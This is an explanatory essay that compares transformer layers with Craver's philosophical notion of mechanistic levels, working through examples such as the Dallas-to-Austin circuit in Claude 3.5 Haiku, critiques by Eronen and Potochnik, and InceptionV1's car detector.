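# Mechanistic levels and architectural layers in neural networks

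## What are the parts of a neural network, and what is a mechanism?

Mechanistic levels and architectural layers are two ways of ordering the parts of a neural network. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps, using numerical settings learned from examples. Its layers are the successive stages of that arithmetic, so layer 5 computes on what layers 1 to 4 have produced. Mechanistic levels are an idea from the philosophy of science, in which one thing is at a lower level than another when it is a working component of what the other does, as the opening of a valve is a component of a heart's pumping.

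Both orderings appear in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "mechanism" for whatever organisation of a model's internal activity produces a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field is looking for the same kind of explanation that philosophers have described in biology and neuroscience, and that it often assumes a network has one correct division into parts. To judge this argument, a reader needs to know which parts a network could be divided into and what philosophers require of a mechanism.

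### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains a sentence that is convenient to follow through a transformer. The paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin".

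The text is first split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. There are ten here if each word and the colon count as one token. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, these vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. From then on, the model works on ten vectors side by side, one for each position in the text. The paper calls the running vector at a position the residual stream.

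A layer changes these vectors in two steps, first with a set of attention heads and then with an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Both "read" the stream by multiplying it by a table of weights and "write" to it by adding their result. Weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes three short vectors from the stream, called a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the larger the share of attention the second position gets, and the shares add up to one. Suppose a head at the final "is" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Dallas" and 0.2 to "capital". It then adds 0.8 times the value at "Dallas" to 0.2 times the value at "capital", multiplies the sum by another table of weights, and adds the result to the stream at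 "is". The heads in a layer do this in parallel, each with its own weights. In this type of language model, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so "Dallas" receives nothing from "is".

Only attention heads carry information from one position to another in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. At the last position in the Dallas sentence, such a model would have only the vector for "is", so it could at best reproduce how often various words follow "is" in general. Any information about Dallas that the real model uses at that position must have arrived through attention heads.

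The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each number through a simple non-linear function. In the original transformer, this function replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying by a second table then shrinks the list back to the size of the stream. A neuron is one entry in the longer list. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming information and recalling facts, which is the kind of work needed to get from Dallas to Texas.

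One line of algebra covers a whole layer:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

The letter l counts the layers already passed. x(l) is the residual stream at that point, meaning the vectors at all positions, and x(0) is the set of vectors that the model looked up at the start. f(x(l)) is what the next layer's heads and MLP compute from the stream, and x(l+1) is the stream after they have added it. Each layer has its own weights, so f differs between layers. It also combines two steps within a layer. The MLP reads the stream after the heads have written to it, so f(x) = Attn(x) + MLP(x + Attn(x)), where Attn(x) is the sum of what the heads write. Real transformers also rescale the vectors before each reading. Barez and colleagues, like Elhage and colleagues, leave this out of the formula on the grounds that most of it can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights.

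Applying the formula again and again gives, for a model with L layers,

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1)).

The final stream is thus the sum of the starting vectors and everything the layers have written. Each layer's contribution still depends on those before it, so it can't be studied entirely on its own. For example, f(x(5)) depends on x(5), which already contains the output of five layers. What a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a layer near the end can directly read what a layer near the beginning wrote.

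After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, and "Austin" gets the highest one. This run from input to output is called a forward pass. To write a longer answer, the model adds the new token to the text and runs another pass. The Dallas sentence therefore goes through every layer before the model produces its first word. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 96 layers.

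### Features, circuits and interventions

Engineers build a network out of weights, neurons, heads and layers, but these need not be the parts that best explain what the trained model does. A single neuron often responds strongly to several things that have nothing obvious in common, a condition known as polysemanticity, so many researchers have moved from neurons to features. A feature is a pattern of activity, often a direction in the space of possible vectors, that researchers take to stand for something. For example, the residual stream might point further along a particular direction when Texas is relevant. Barez and colleagues ask that changing the pattern also change the behaviour connected with it, so a correlation alone is not enough. Williams and colleagues point out that the literature uses "feature" both for the pattern inside the model and for the thing outside that it represents.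 The first sense is the useful one when the question is about parts, because only the pattern is in the network.

Superposition is the leading explanation of why neurons respond to such mixtures. In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. A model could therefore store many more features than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in many features and the features interfering with one another somewhat. This remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own, so a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition.

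If features overlap in this way, a tool has to separate them. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that approximates a layer's activity h as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary entries and z lists how strongly each entry is present. Training favours accurate reconstruction of h and penalises activity in z, which leaves most of z at zero. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. However, the dictionary depends partly on the researchers' choices. Williams and colleagues discuss feature splitting, in which one setting of the tool yields a single feature and another yields several finer ones, with no agreed principle for preferring either. This makes a list of a model's features much less settled than a list of its attention heads.

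A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers hold responsible for a particular task. Its nodes are heads, MLPs, neurons or features, and its edges are flows of information between them. For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features that stand in for the neurons of the model's MLPs. They grouped features of similar meaning by hand and traced how the groups influenced each other. "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote features for saying "Austin". The model also used a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

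That graph describes an imperfect substitute for the model, so testing whether the model itself works this way requires interfering with it. Ablation removes a part's activity, for example by setting it to zero, and patching replaces it with the part's activity on a different input. Lindsey and colleagues went further than ordinary ablation and set a group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activity. When they did this to the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying the name of some capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. In another experiment, similar to patching, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

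The second result is hard to explain unless something in the model acts as an intermediate step that identifies the state. But this is a single, selected example. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What makes something a mechanism

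Philosophers of science took up the question of what makes a set of parts a mechanism in earnest in the 1990s, mostly with biology in mind. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) gave one of the standard answers in *Thinking about Mechanisms*. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from some starting condition to some end condition. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what those things do.

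Their main example is how a signal passes from one nerve cell to the next. The first cell releases molecules of neurotransmitter, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. The phenomenon to be explained is the passage of the signal. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. Transmission also depends on how these are organised. The cells must be close enough together for diffusion to work, the molecule must have the right shape and charge for the receptor, and release must come before binding.

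Later authors have mostly settled on a looser definition. According to the encyclopedia article *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a widely accepted minimal definition is that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. This definition doesn't require regularity, so it allows for mechanisms that work only once. It still refers to a phenomenon, which determines what belongs to the mechanism. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can also write rhyming couplets, and Lindsey and colleagues found features in it for the sound a line should end on. Those features are in the same network as the "Texas" features, but if they contribute nothing to naming the capital of Texas, they are only parts of the network and not components of the mechanism for naming it.

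The definition fits the Dallas sentence fairly well. The phenomenon is a relation between inputs and outputs, namely that the model names the right capital when given a sentence of this form. The entities are heads, MLPs or features, and their activities include moving information to the last position and promoting one feature based on another. The organisation includes the order of the layers and which components read what from the stream. The weights are neither input nor output and do not change during a forward pass, but they can be counted among what Machamer and colleagues call "set-up conditions". They prefer this term to "inputs" because much of what matters at the start, like the structure of a channel in a cell membrane, is already part of the mechanism and does not enter from outside.

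*Mechanisms in Science* uses an expanding balloon to distinguish two meanings of "responsible for". We can explain the expansion by its cause, which is that someone heated the balloon, or by what makes it up, which is the molecules inside moving and striking the wall harder. The heating is not itself part of the expansion.

### Two meanings of "higher level"

Researchers use "level" sometimes for one of these two relations and sometimes for the other. In an early study recounted by Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus found that the first layers of an image classifier responded to edges and the deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns. Deeper layers are often called "higher-level" for that reason. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) instead describes neurons and circuits as low-level components from which researchers build up an understanding of the whole. "Low"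 here refers to the size of the unit, so a neuron in the last layer is as low-level as one in the first. Lindsey and colleagues apply the terms to what features represent, calling a feature for a specific word low-level and one for a sentiment or a plan high-level.

Craver, in *Levels* (2015), warns that the metaphor of levels invites this kind of equivocation, and proposes asking of each use which items it sorts and what relation puts one above another. Layers are stages of a computation, and one layer is "higher" than another because it works on what the other has produced. Craver, in *Levels of mechanisms*, accordingly treats levels of processing as a kind of causal level. A larger unit, such as a circuit, is higher than smaller units because they are its parts. One unit can be higher than another in either sense without being higher in the other. A neuron in layer 20 may depend on a neuron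 in layer 3 and respond to something far more complex, but the neuron in layer 3 is not part of it. An attention head in layer 3 is part of any circuit it works in, but the circuit does not come after the head, since it is already running when the head runs.

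## What puts one thing at a lower mechanistic level than another?

Craver developed the best-known answer in a 2001 article and a 2007 book, *Explaining the Brain*, and revised it in *Levels*. On his account, lower levels consist of working parts, so the main difficulties are deciding what makes a part a working part and excluding other ideas that people associate with the word "level".

### Three questions about levels

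Craver asks three questions about a use of the word "level". The relata question is what the use ranks, the relations question is what puts one item above another, and the placement question is what puts two items at the same level. Levels of size rank physical objects. Larger objects are higher, and objects of roughly the same size share a level, as puffins do with porcupines and hydrogen atoms do with oxygen atoms. Levels of control rank agents, and a major is above a corporal because the major gives the orders.

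Confusion about levels starts when people expect rankings by composition, size and scientific field to coincide. In 1958, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed six levels for the whole of nature: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. Things on each level were made of things from the level below. Each level also had its own science, which Oppenheim and Putnam expected the science below it to explain eventually. Craver replies that the sciences don't line up with parts and wholes. Neuroscience alone covers everything from ions to the behaviour of whole animals, and several sciences study cells. Size doesn't match the order of the sciences either. Astrophysicists study much larger things than economists do, but it would be odd to call astrophysics the higher-level science.

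Craver's own account concerns the world and not the sciences. He writes S for a mechanism as a whole and ψ-ing for what it does, and X for one of its parts and φ-ing for what that part does. His definition is then:

X's φ-ing is at a lower level than S's ψ-ing if and only if it is a component in S's ψ-ing.

The Greek letters stand for verbs. If S is a heart and ψ-ing is pumping blood, X could be a valve and φ-ing its opening. To be a component, the opening must be part of the pumping in space and time, so it has to happen inside the heart while the heart pumps. It must also be relevant, which means it contributes to the pumping.

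This definition relates activities or properties, not objects. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, used a looser version in which an item X is lower than an item S if X is a component in the mechanism for some activity of S. One reason for the newer wording is that, as Craver notes, people explain why an elephant has large ears or how it circulates its blood, not the elephant itself, and different parts matter for each explanation. Another is that parts that do a job together need not form an ordinary object. A synapse, the junction at which one nerve cell signals to another, consists of the end of one cell, a piece of a second cell and the gap between them. It is neither a cell nor part of a cell, and it counts as one thing only because its parts together pass on a signal.

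### From a maze to a receptor

In Craver's main example, the top-level activity is an animal learning to run efficiently through a maze. One component is the work of the hippocampus, a brain region that researchers believe forms a map of locations and directions in the maze. The hippocampus can form this map partly because of long-term potentiation (LTP) in the synapses between its pyramidal cells, a common type of nerve cell. In LTP, a synapse transmits signals more strongly after a rapid burst of stimulation.

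LTP has components too. The burst excites the receiving cell and changes the voltage across its membrane, which opens proteins called NMDA receptors. Further steps then strengthen the synapse. The opening of an NMDA receptor is therefore at a lower level than LTP, which is lower than forming the map, which is lower than learning the maze. One could continue down into the chemistry of the receptor.

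The four levels come from repeatedly asking which activities, organised in which way, make up a given activity. Nobody has to assume in advance that brains have a "molecular level" or a "cellular level". Craver and Bechtel add that, in practice, scientists stop when they reach parts they regard as unproblematic or lack the tools to take apart. Most explanations go down only a few levels.

In this example, the lower levels also contain smaller and faster things. That follows from the definition, because a component can't be larger or take longer than the whole it belongs to. But the receptor is at a lower level because it contributes to what the whole does, not because it is small. A louse on a whale is thousands of times smaller than the whale, but it is not at a lower mechanistic level unless it contributes to something the whale does.

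### Which parts count

Oppenheim and Putnam used mereology, a formal theory of parts and wholes, for their six levels. Craver goes through four of mereology's usual principles and finds that each needs changing or restricting before it fits biology.

One principle of mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes, is that everything is a part of itself. This would put every hippocampus at a lower level than itself, so only proper parts can count. Another principle is that any two things together form a whole. The starting pitchers of the New York Yankees and the scattered remains of an old Chevrolet would then form a whole, but it does nothing that needs a mechanistic explanation. Mereology also allows a dog to be divided into four slices of equal length, whereas a biologist looks for units that work partly on their own and contribute to what the dog does.

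Mereology also treats things with all the same parts as the same thing. Suppose someone rearranged the cells of a hippocampus into a bust of the Dalai Lama. The bust would have the same parts as the hippocampus, but it could not form a map of a maze. How parts are arranged matters to nearly everything biologists explain.

The remaining principle, transitivity, is that a part of a part is a part of the whole. It seems to fail for working parts. Eric is part of a championship pool team, and his hair is part of Eric, but his hair is not part of the team. Craver thinks transitivity holds, at least in many cases, if we start with an activity. The team's victory depended on Eric's shot, and the shot depended on the contraction of muscles in his arm, so the contraction contributed to the victory. His hair is excluded because it contributed to neither the shot nor the victory. To get this result,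 we have to judge relevance at every step by the activity at the top of the hierarchy.

This depends heavily on the notion of relevance. In *Levels*, Craver settles for a working definition. A relevant part is a necessary member of some collection of parts that together are sufficient for the phenomenon, though it is not sufficient on its own. A different collection might also have been sufficient, so the definition allows for mechanisms with backups.

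### Sums and organised wholes

Some properties of a whole are just the sum of its parts' properties. The mass of a hippocampus is the sum of the masses of its cells, and the current through a channel in a cell membrane is the sum of the charges that individual ions carry. Craver, following the philosopher William Wimsatt, calls such properties aggregates and uses Wimsatt's tests to identify them. An aggregate changes in proportion when we add or remove parts, and stays the same when we swap parts with one another or rearrange them. The mass of the hippocampus passes these tests, since its cells would weigh just as much in any arrangement, but its ability to process information fails them.

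A toy network shows how a sum can still fail the tests. Its stream holds a single number, which starts at 1. Layer 1 adds twice the number it reads, and layer 2 adds the square of the number it reads. The stream goes from 1 to 3 and then to 12, which is the starting number plus the two contributions (1 + 2 + 9). Without layer 1, the result is 2. This is a drop of 10, although layer 1 added only 2, because layer 2 now reads 1 instead of 3. If the layers are swapped, the result is 6. The final residual stream of a transformer is the same kind of sum, so it is not an aggregate of the layers in Wimsatt's sense.

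Craver reserves "mechanism" for wholes that are not aggregates and whose parts interact. His broader term, "levels of organization", also covers aggregates. The difference between mechanisms and aggregates is a matter of degree. Strict aggregates are rare, and according to relativity even the mass of a sand pile depends very slightly on how the grains lie. Most mechanisms have some parts whose contributions roughly add up and others whose arrangement is crucial. Much of what brains do depends both on ion flows, which are close to sums, and on precise relations between the activities of many cells.

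Organised parts can do things together that none of them can do alone. Two toothpicks laid across each other can work as a lever, and one toothpick can't. Craver considers this a banal fact, though some writers call it emergence and find it mysterious. In a mechanism as complicated as long-term potentiation (LTP), people's own limits may keep them from predicting how a change in one part will affect the whole, but the mechanism is still the same kind of thing as a simpler one. Some philosophers defend a stronger sort of emergence, in which the organised parts can't explain a property of the whole. Such a property would not be at a higher mechanistic level, because Craver defines the lower level as what makes up and explains the higher one.

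### Levels within one phenomenon

Since everything in a hierarchy has to contribute to the activity at the top, mechanistic levels are local. The hippocampus and a nephron, one of the kidney's filtering units, can't be compared by level because neither is a component in what the other does. Craver thinks we can find out how many levels a phenomenon has, and what is on them, only by investigating that phenomenon. Similarly, the "Texas" features and the rhyming features of Claude 3.5 Haiku would not be at higher or lower levels than each other unless one contributes to what the other does.

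The relation also holds between particular things before it holds between kinds. Craver compares the claims that this pyramidal cell is at a lower level than this hippocampus, that pyramidal cells are at a lower level than hippocampi, and that cells are at a lower level than organs. The first claim is true if the cell is a component in the hippocampal activity under discussion. The second is doubtful, because pyramidal cells elsewhere in the brain contribute nothing to any hippocampus. The third is wrong, because it would put the cells of the hippocampus at a lower level than the kidneys, though they play no part in what the kidneys do. Scientists usually talk about kinds, and they can correctly say that the cells that compose hippocampi are at a lower level than the hippocampi they compose.

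Craver gives only a weak and negative answer to when two things are at the *same* level. They must be components in the same mechanism, and neither may be a component in the other. Lindley Darden, another philosopher of mechanisms, pointed out to him that this leads to a puzzle. In the eye, the lens focuses light and the retina converts it into signals in the optic nerve. Both activities are components in the work of the eye and neither is a component in the other, so they count as being at the same level. A rod cell's response to light is a component in what the retina does. But the rod's response and the lens's focusing are also both components in the work of the eye, and neither is a component in the other. The lens is therefore at the same level as both the retina and the rod, although the rod is at a lower level than the retina.

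If A is as tall as B and B is as tall as C, then A is as tall as C, but being at the same level does not always carry over in this way. Craver accepts this result and concludes that being at the same level has no significance in his account. He thinks the result is a problem only for someone who demands that every component have a unique place.

### Why parts and wholes do not cause each other

Craver and Bechtel deny that causation runs up or down between levels, though people often say that learning a maze changes the receptors, or that the receptors bring about the learning. A valve's opening can cause blood to flow into the next chamber, but it can't cause the heart's pumping, because it is part of the pumping.

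There are several arguments that a mechanism and its components do not cause changes in each other. Most theories of causation require a cause and its effect to be wholly distinct. The philosopher David Lewis observed that saying a whole sentence does not cause you to say its first half. Likewise, the opening of the receptors is part of long-term potentiation (LTP), so LTP does not cause it. On another theory, a cause passes something on to its effect, such as energy or charge. But the whole already has any charge that a component has, so there is nothing to pass on. Causes also usually come before their effects, whereas wholes and parts are active at the same time. Finally, causation tends to run one way. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, but the shadow has no effect on the sun. A mechanism and its components depend on each other, since a change in the whole is also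 a change in at least some of its parts.

Craver and Bechtel concede that none of these arguments is decisive. Philosophers have questioned several of the assumptions about causation behind them. Their case also depends on describing the examples another way, as mechanistically mediated effects, which combine ordinary causation with the relation between parts and wholes. Suppose a researcher puts a rat in a maze. This causes the rat to start learning, and the opening of certain receptors is part of that learning. The researcher has affected the receptors without the learning having to cause them to open.

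Upward causation can also seem plausible because the name of a process sometimes refers only to its end result. Craver's example is LTP, in which a burst of stimulation excites the receiving cell, the cell's voltage changes, receptors open and the synapse becomes stronger. If an experimenter skips the early steps and opens the receptors directly, and the synapse becomes stronger, it would be natural to say that the experimenter induced LTP by opening the receptors. This is true if "LTP" means the stronger synapse, but not if it means the whole process, since the stimulation and the change in voltage never took place. In a footnote, Craver allows that if the process is already under way and the experimenter makes the receptors open more than usual, it does seem right to say that this changes the relation between input and output.

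Things of very different sizes can interact causally. Craver and Bechtel find nothing puzzling about viruses infecting an elephant, because the elephant doesn't consist of viruses. They rule out causation only between a whole and its own components. Amin disputes this in *The Philosopher's Error*, arguing that a whole may stand in other relations to its parts besides consisting of them, and that the idea of a causal constraint makes downward causation intelligible.

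### Whether to keep levels at all

Craver's account gives up much of what people expect from levels, and critics have asked whether what remains should be called levels at all. In *No Levels, No Problems*, Eronen (2013) concentrates on the account's weak notion of "same level". The retina has two kinds of light-sensitive cell, rods and cones, and both contain the same type of ion channel doing a corresponding job. One would expect the channels in rods and cones to be at the same level. Whether Craver's account puts them there depends on what counts as a "component".

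Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, presents this as a dilemma. If components include the parts of parts, the channels are at the same level, but so are a cone and a channel inside a rod, as in Darden's puzzle. Nearly everything in a mechanism then shares a level. We could avoid this by saying that only *direct* components share a level, meaning those that aren't components of any other component. But then the channels in rods and cones can't be at the same level, since they belong to different cells. The outer segment of a rod and a single sodium ion, however, can both be direct components of the rod's mechanism for converting light, so they would share a level even though Eronen estimates that they differ in scale by a factor of at least ten million.

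Eronen also finds a conflict with Craver and Bechtel's claim that causal relations hold exclusively within levels. When a rod signals to the next cell in the retina, it releases glutamate molecules, which bind to sites on the other cell's receptors. The molecules are components of the small sacs that release them, and the binding sites are components of the receptors. The molecules and binding sites clearly interact, yet they are not at the same level if only direct components of the same mechanism share a level.

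This is a fair objection to the 2007 wording, but a small change repairs the view. We can restate the ban without mentioning "same level", as the claim that a whole and its components don't cause each other. Glutamate is not a component of the receptor it binds to, so the restated ban allows them to interact. Eronen accepts a ban of this kind. He also reports that Craver told him he no longer thought a criterion for "same level" was necessary. Craver takes the same position in *Levels*.

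Eronen argues that a theory in which things can be at different levels but never at the same level is no longer a theory of levels. He proposes replacing the notion of levels with two better-defined notions, composition and scale. Composition is the relation between a mechanism and its parts. Scale covers differences in size, speed or force, whether or not one thing is part of another. On this view, the channels in rods and cones are simply at the same scale. He accepts the word "level" only as shorthand for one of these two notions.

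Eronen also doesn't think scientists would miss the concept much. He searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience*, about 16,500 articles, for the phrase "cellular level" and found it in 572, less than 3.5%. "Molecular level" appeared in 269 and "behavioral level" in 212. Elsewhere he adds that when neuroscientists do speak of levels, they mostly mean levels of processing, such as successive stages in vision. These counts measure how often a few phrases appear, not how often neuroscientists explain an activity by taking it apart in the way Craver describes. Eronen doesn't doubt that they do this or that it matters.

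Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, goes further. She expects a concept of levels to let us compare different things, such as the levels in an elephant with those in another organism. Composition can't do this. A sodium ion may be part of an elephant or a glass of salt water, and may move from one to the other, so its level would depend on where it was. Many multicellular organisms have no organs, so the next level below those organisms would have to be cells. Potochnik concludes that composition produces nests, in which one thing contains another, rather than levels. She makes the same point about mechanistic composition, which also varies with what researchers are trying to explain.

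Other philosophers defend levels as a rough guide for research, useful despite its exceptions. Eronen joined them in a 2018 paper with Daniel Brooks. Potochnik doubts that the guide is worth having. She argues that researchers can take a system apart without assuming that it has levels, and that both scientists and philosophers have repeatedly slipped from one meaning of the word to another. She also suspects that the picture of systems as divided into levels is often wrong, because outside influences shape local behaviour more than it would lead us to expect, and suggests that thinking in terms of networks might be more useful. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a 2026 paper on how brains store memories, also expresses scepticism that levels pick out anything real. It describes circuits and networks of nerve cells as simplified models of overlapping structures that cut across levels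 of composition.

Potochnik's nests are very close to what Craver means by local levels, and he never claimed that these allow comparisons between an elephant and something else. So much of their disagreement is about the word "level". Craver thinks asking people to give up the metaphor is about as promising as asking them to give up metaphors of weight. The abstract of his talk *Defending Levels* (2022) calls eliminating levels an over-reaction to a real problem. It recommends keeping several concepts of level for different purposes, such as explaining a phenomenon by its parts or describing one system from different points of view, without confusing them. Another talk at the same symposium, *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* (2022), explores dropping the word in all but the most specific uses.

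Wimsatt drew two pictures of levels. In the first, he plotted how regular and predictable things are against their size, and the levels were the peaks of the resulting waves. In the second, levels form a tree whose branches follow what things consist of. Craver points out that nobody has tested the hypothesis behind the waves and that it is hard to say how to measure predictability. The tree fits Craver's own account much better, because different wholes can have different branches. "Defending levels by trading waves for trees", his 2025 article in *Synthese*, appears from its title to base his defence of levels on replacing the first picture with the second.

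A further objection is that even the tree may not exist independently of us. Craver has argued for a "perspectivalist" view of functions, on which what a part is for depends partly on what investigators want to understand. But a part gets its place in a mechanistic hierarchy from what it contributes to the activity at the top. If investigators' interests help settle which activity that is and what the parts are for, they also help settle the hierarchy. For instance, nerve cells affect their neighbours through the electric field around them as well as through synapses. Someone explaining transmission at a single synapse may treat the field as a by-product, while someone explaining why neighbouring cells fire together may have to count it as a working part.

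Craver accepts a good deal of this in *Levels*. He writes that one system can have entirely different hierarchies of parts depending on the phenomenon, and that levels of organisation are in a sense levels of explanation. He can still hold that, once someone has chosen a phenomenon, the world determines what contributes to it. Whether the opening of NMDA receptors contributes to learning a maze, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But he can't also hold that a brain or a neural network has a single hierarchy of mechanisms regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

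## Are the layers of a network levels of mechanisms?

The layers of a network run in the same order regardless of the phenomenon being explained. Layer 5 of a transformer runs after layer 4 and before layer 6, whether the model is naming a capital or finishing a couplet. Mechanistic levels have no such fixed order, because the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism and how they nest. This suggests that layers are not mechanistic levels. A more basic reason to think so is that one layer causally affects the next, and a cause is not part of its effect.

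### Levels of processing

Craver describes this other ordering, called levels of processing, in a footnote to *Levels*. It ranks processing units, such as brain regions or computational modules, by whether they are upstream or downstream of one another in the flow of information. For example, in early vision, information passes from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the primary visual cortex. The retina is the lowest of these levels and the cortex is the highest. They could equally be called the earliest and the latest, or the shallowest and the deepest.

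Craver groups levels of processing with levels of control, such as military ranks, because causal relations define both. He separates them from levels of organisation, which include levels of mechanisms and do not come before or after one another.

In 1972, the psychologists Craik and Lockhart used "depth" in another sense. Their "levels of processing" referred to the depth of semantic or cognitive processing, so that attending to what a word means is deeper than attending to how it looks. A later layer in a network is by definition deeper in the flow of information, but whether it also deals more with meaning has to be tested by experiment.

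### The three questions applied to layers

Craver's three questions show the difference. The items ranked are layers, or more exactly what each layer does during a forward pass. Layer 6 is above layer 5 because it reads the stream after layer 5 has written to it. Two units are at the same level if they belong to the same layer, which roughly means they read the stream at the same stage.

A layer number gives only a rough position in the order of computation, because in many transformers the MLP runs after the attention heads of its own layer. This is the case in GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*). In Pythia, a family of open models, the heads and the MLP run in parallel. Even so, layers are far better than mechanistic levels for placing components relative to one another. Any two heads in GPT-2 can be compared by layer,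 even if they never contribute to the same task, whereas mechanistic levels don't allow comparisons between such heads.

Layer 5 also has the features of a cause that Craver and Bechtel found missing from the relation between a component and its mechanism. It finishes before layer 6 starts, and the two layers have separate weights and do separate things. Layer 5 passes on the vector it adds to the stream, and the influence runs one way. The toy network from earlier, in which layer 1 adds twice the number it reads and layer 2 adds the square, shows this one-way influence. If we skip layer 1, layer 2 adds 1 instead of 9, but layer 1 still adds 2 if we skip layer 2.

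Yet both toy layers are components of the network's mechanism for turning 1 into 12. The same reasoning applies to the Dallas sentence. Let S be the model and ψ-ing its production of "Austin" from that sentence. Let X be layer 5 and φ-ing what it computes and adds to the stream. If layer 5's φ-ing contributes to producing "Austin", it is a component and sits one mechanistic level below the whole pass. The same is true of layer 6's work. Neither layer's work is a component of the other's, so they are at the same mechanistic level in Craver's weak sense. GPT-3's 96 layers therefore give it 96 levels of processing, but if each layer contributes and we don't divide the layers further, there are only two mechanistic levels, the whole pass and the layers.

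Layer 5 supplies the input to layer 6 and is not a part of it, though the notation can suggest otherwise. If we replace x(5) in the formula x(6) = x(5) + f(x(5)) with the expression for how layer 5 produced it, layer 5's computation appears inside the brackets of layer 6's. The brackets only show which values depend on which. Layer 5 is part of "the network up to layer 6", but that phrase refers to all six layers, not just the sixth.

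We can also correctly say that layer 5 helps cause the word "Austin", because the word is the product at the end of the pass and layer 5 is part of the process that leads to it. Craver draws this distinction between process and product for long-term potentiation (LTP).

### The car detector

The two orderings are harder to keep apart when an early layer represents the parts of something and a later layer represents the whole. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report a good example from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activity for one patch of the picture at a time, and replaces a negative total with zero.

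One neuron in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network, responds to cars. Features from earlier layers excite it when they detect wheels at the bottom of the patch and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues point out that a car is "composed from wheels and windows", and a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

The wheel detector is a separate neuron in an earlier layer, not a part of the car detector in the way that a wheel is part of a car. It raises the car detector's activity through positive weights. A photograph of a bicycle could activate the wheel detector without activating the car detector. An experimenter could also set the car detector to a high value while the wheel detector stayed at zero, and no part of the car detector's activity would be missing. A heart, by contrast, can't pump while all its parts stay still. The car detector's working parts are the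 steps of its arithmetic, which multiply inputs by weights, add the results and replace negative totals with zero. These steps are at a lower mechanistic level than the car detector's response to a car, while the wheel detector is upstream of the car detector.

Other circuits in the same network show that what neurons represent is a poor guide to how they are related. Curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The earlier detectors excite them if their orientations are similar and inhibit them if their orientations are opposed. A curve bending the opposite way is not part of the curve being detected, but its detector is just as much an upstream cause. The network also has one pathway for dogs' heads facing left and another for those facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then both excite neurons that respond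 to heads facing either way. A left-facing head is a kind of dog's head rather than a part of one.

An upstream detector does not always represent a part of what a downstream detector represents. The car detector is the clearest example, because the next layer has no neuron devoted to cars and spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, which do not have cars as parts.

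The wheel detector is part of the circuit for detecting cars. The phenomenon is that a photograph of a car produces activity that indicates a car. The wheel, window and car detectors all contribute to this, so they are all one mechanistic level below the circuit. "Car detector" can also refer to the whole process that ends with the mixed4c neuron becoming active. In that sense the wheel detector is a component of the car detector, but so is the mixed4c neuron.

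The causal side of this account is well supported, because earlier neurons in such a network can affect later ones only through the weights, which researchers can read. The labels are less certain, because Olah and colleagues accept that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron that seems to detect wheels may have other functions too.

### Layers and visual areas

People often compare the layers of an image classifier with successive areas of the visual system. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe how research on both has moved from studying single selective neurons to studying the joint activity of many. They use "level" in both senses discussed earlier, calling the simple features of early layers "lower-level" and placing analyses of whole populations of units "one level up in complexity" from circuits.

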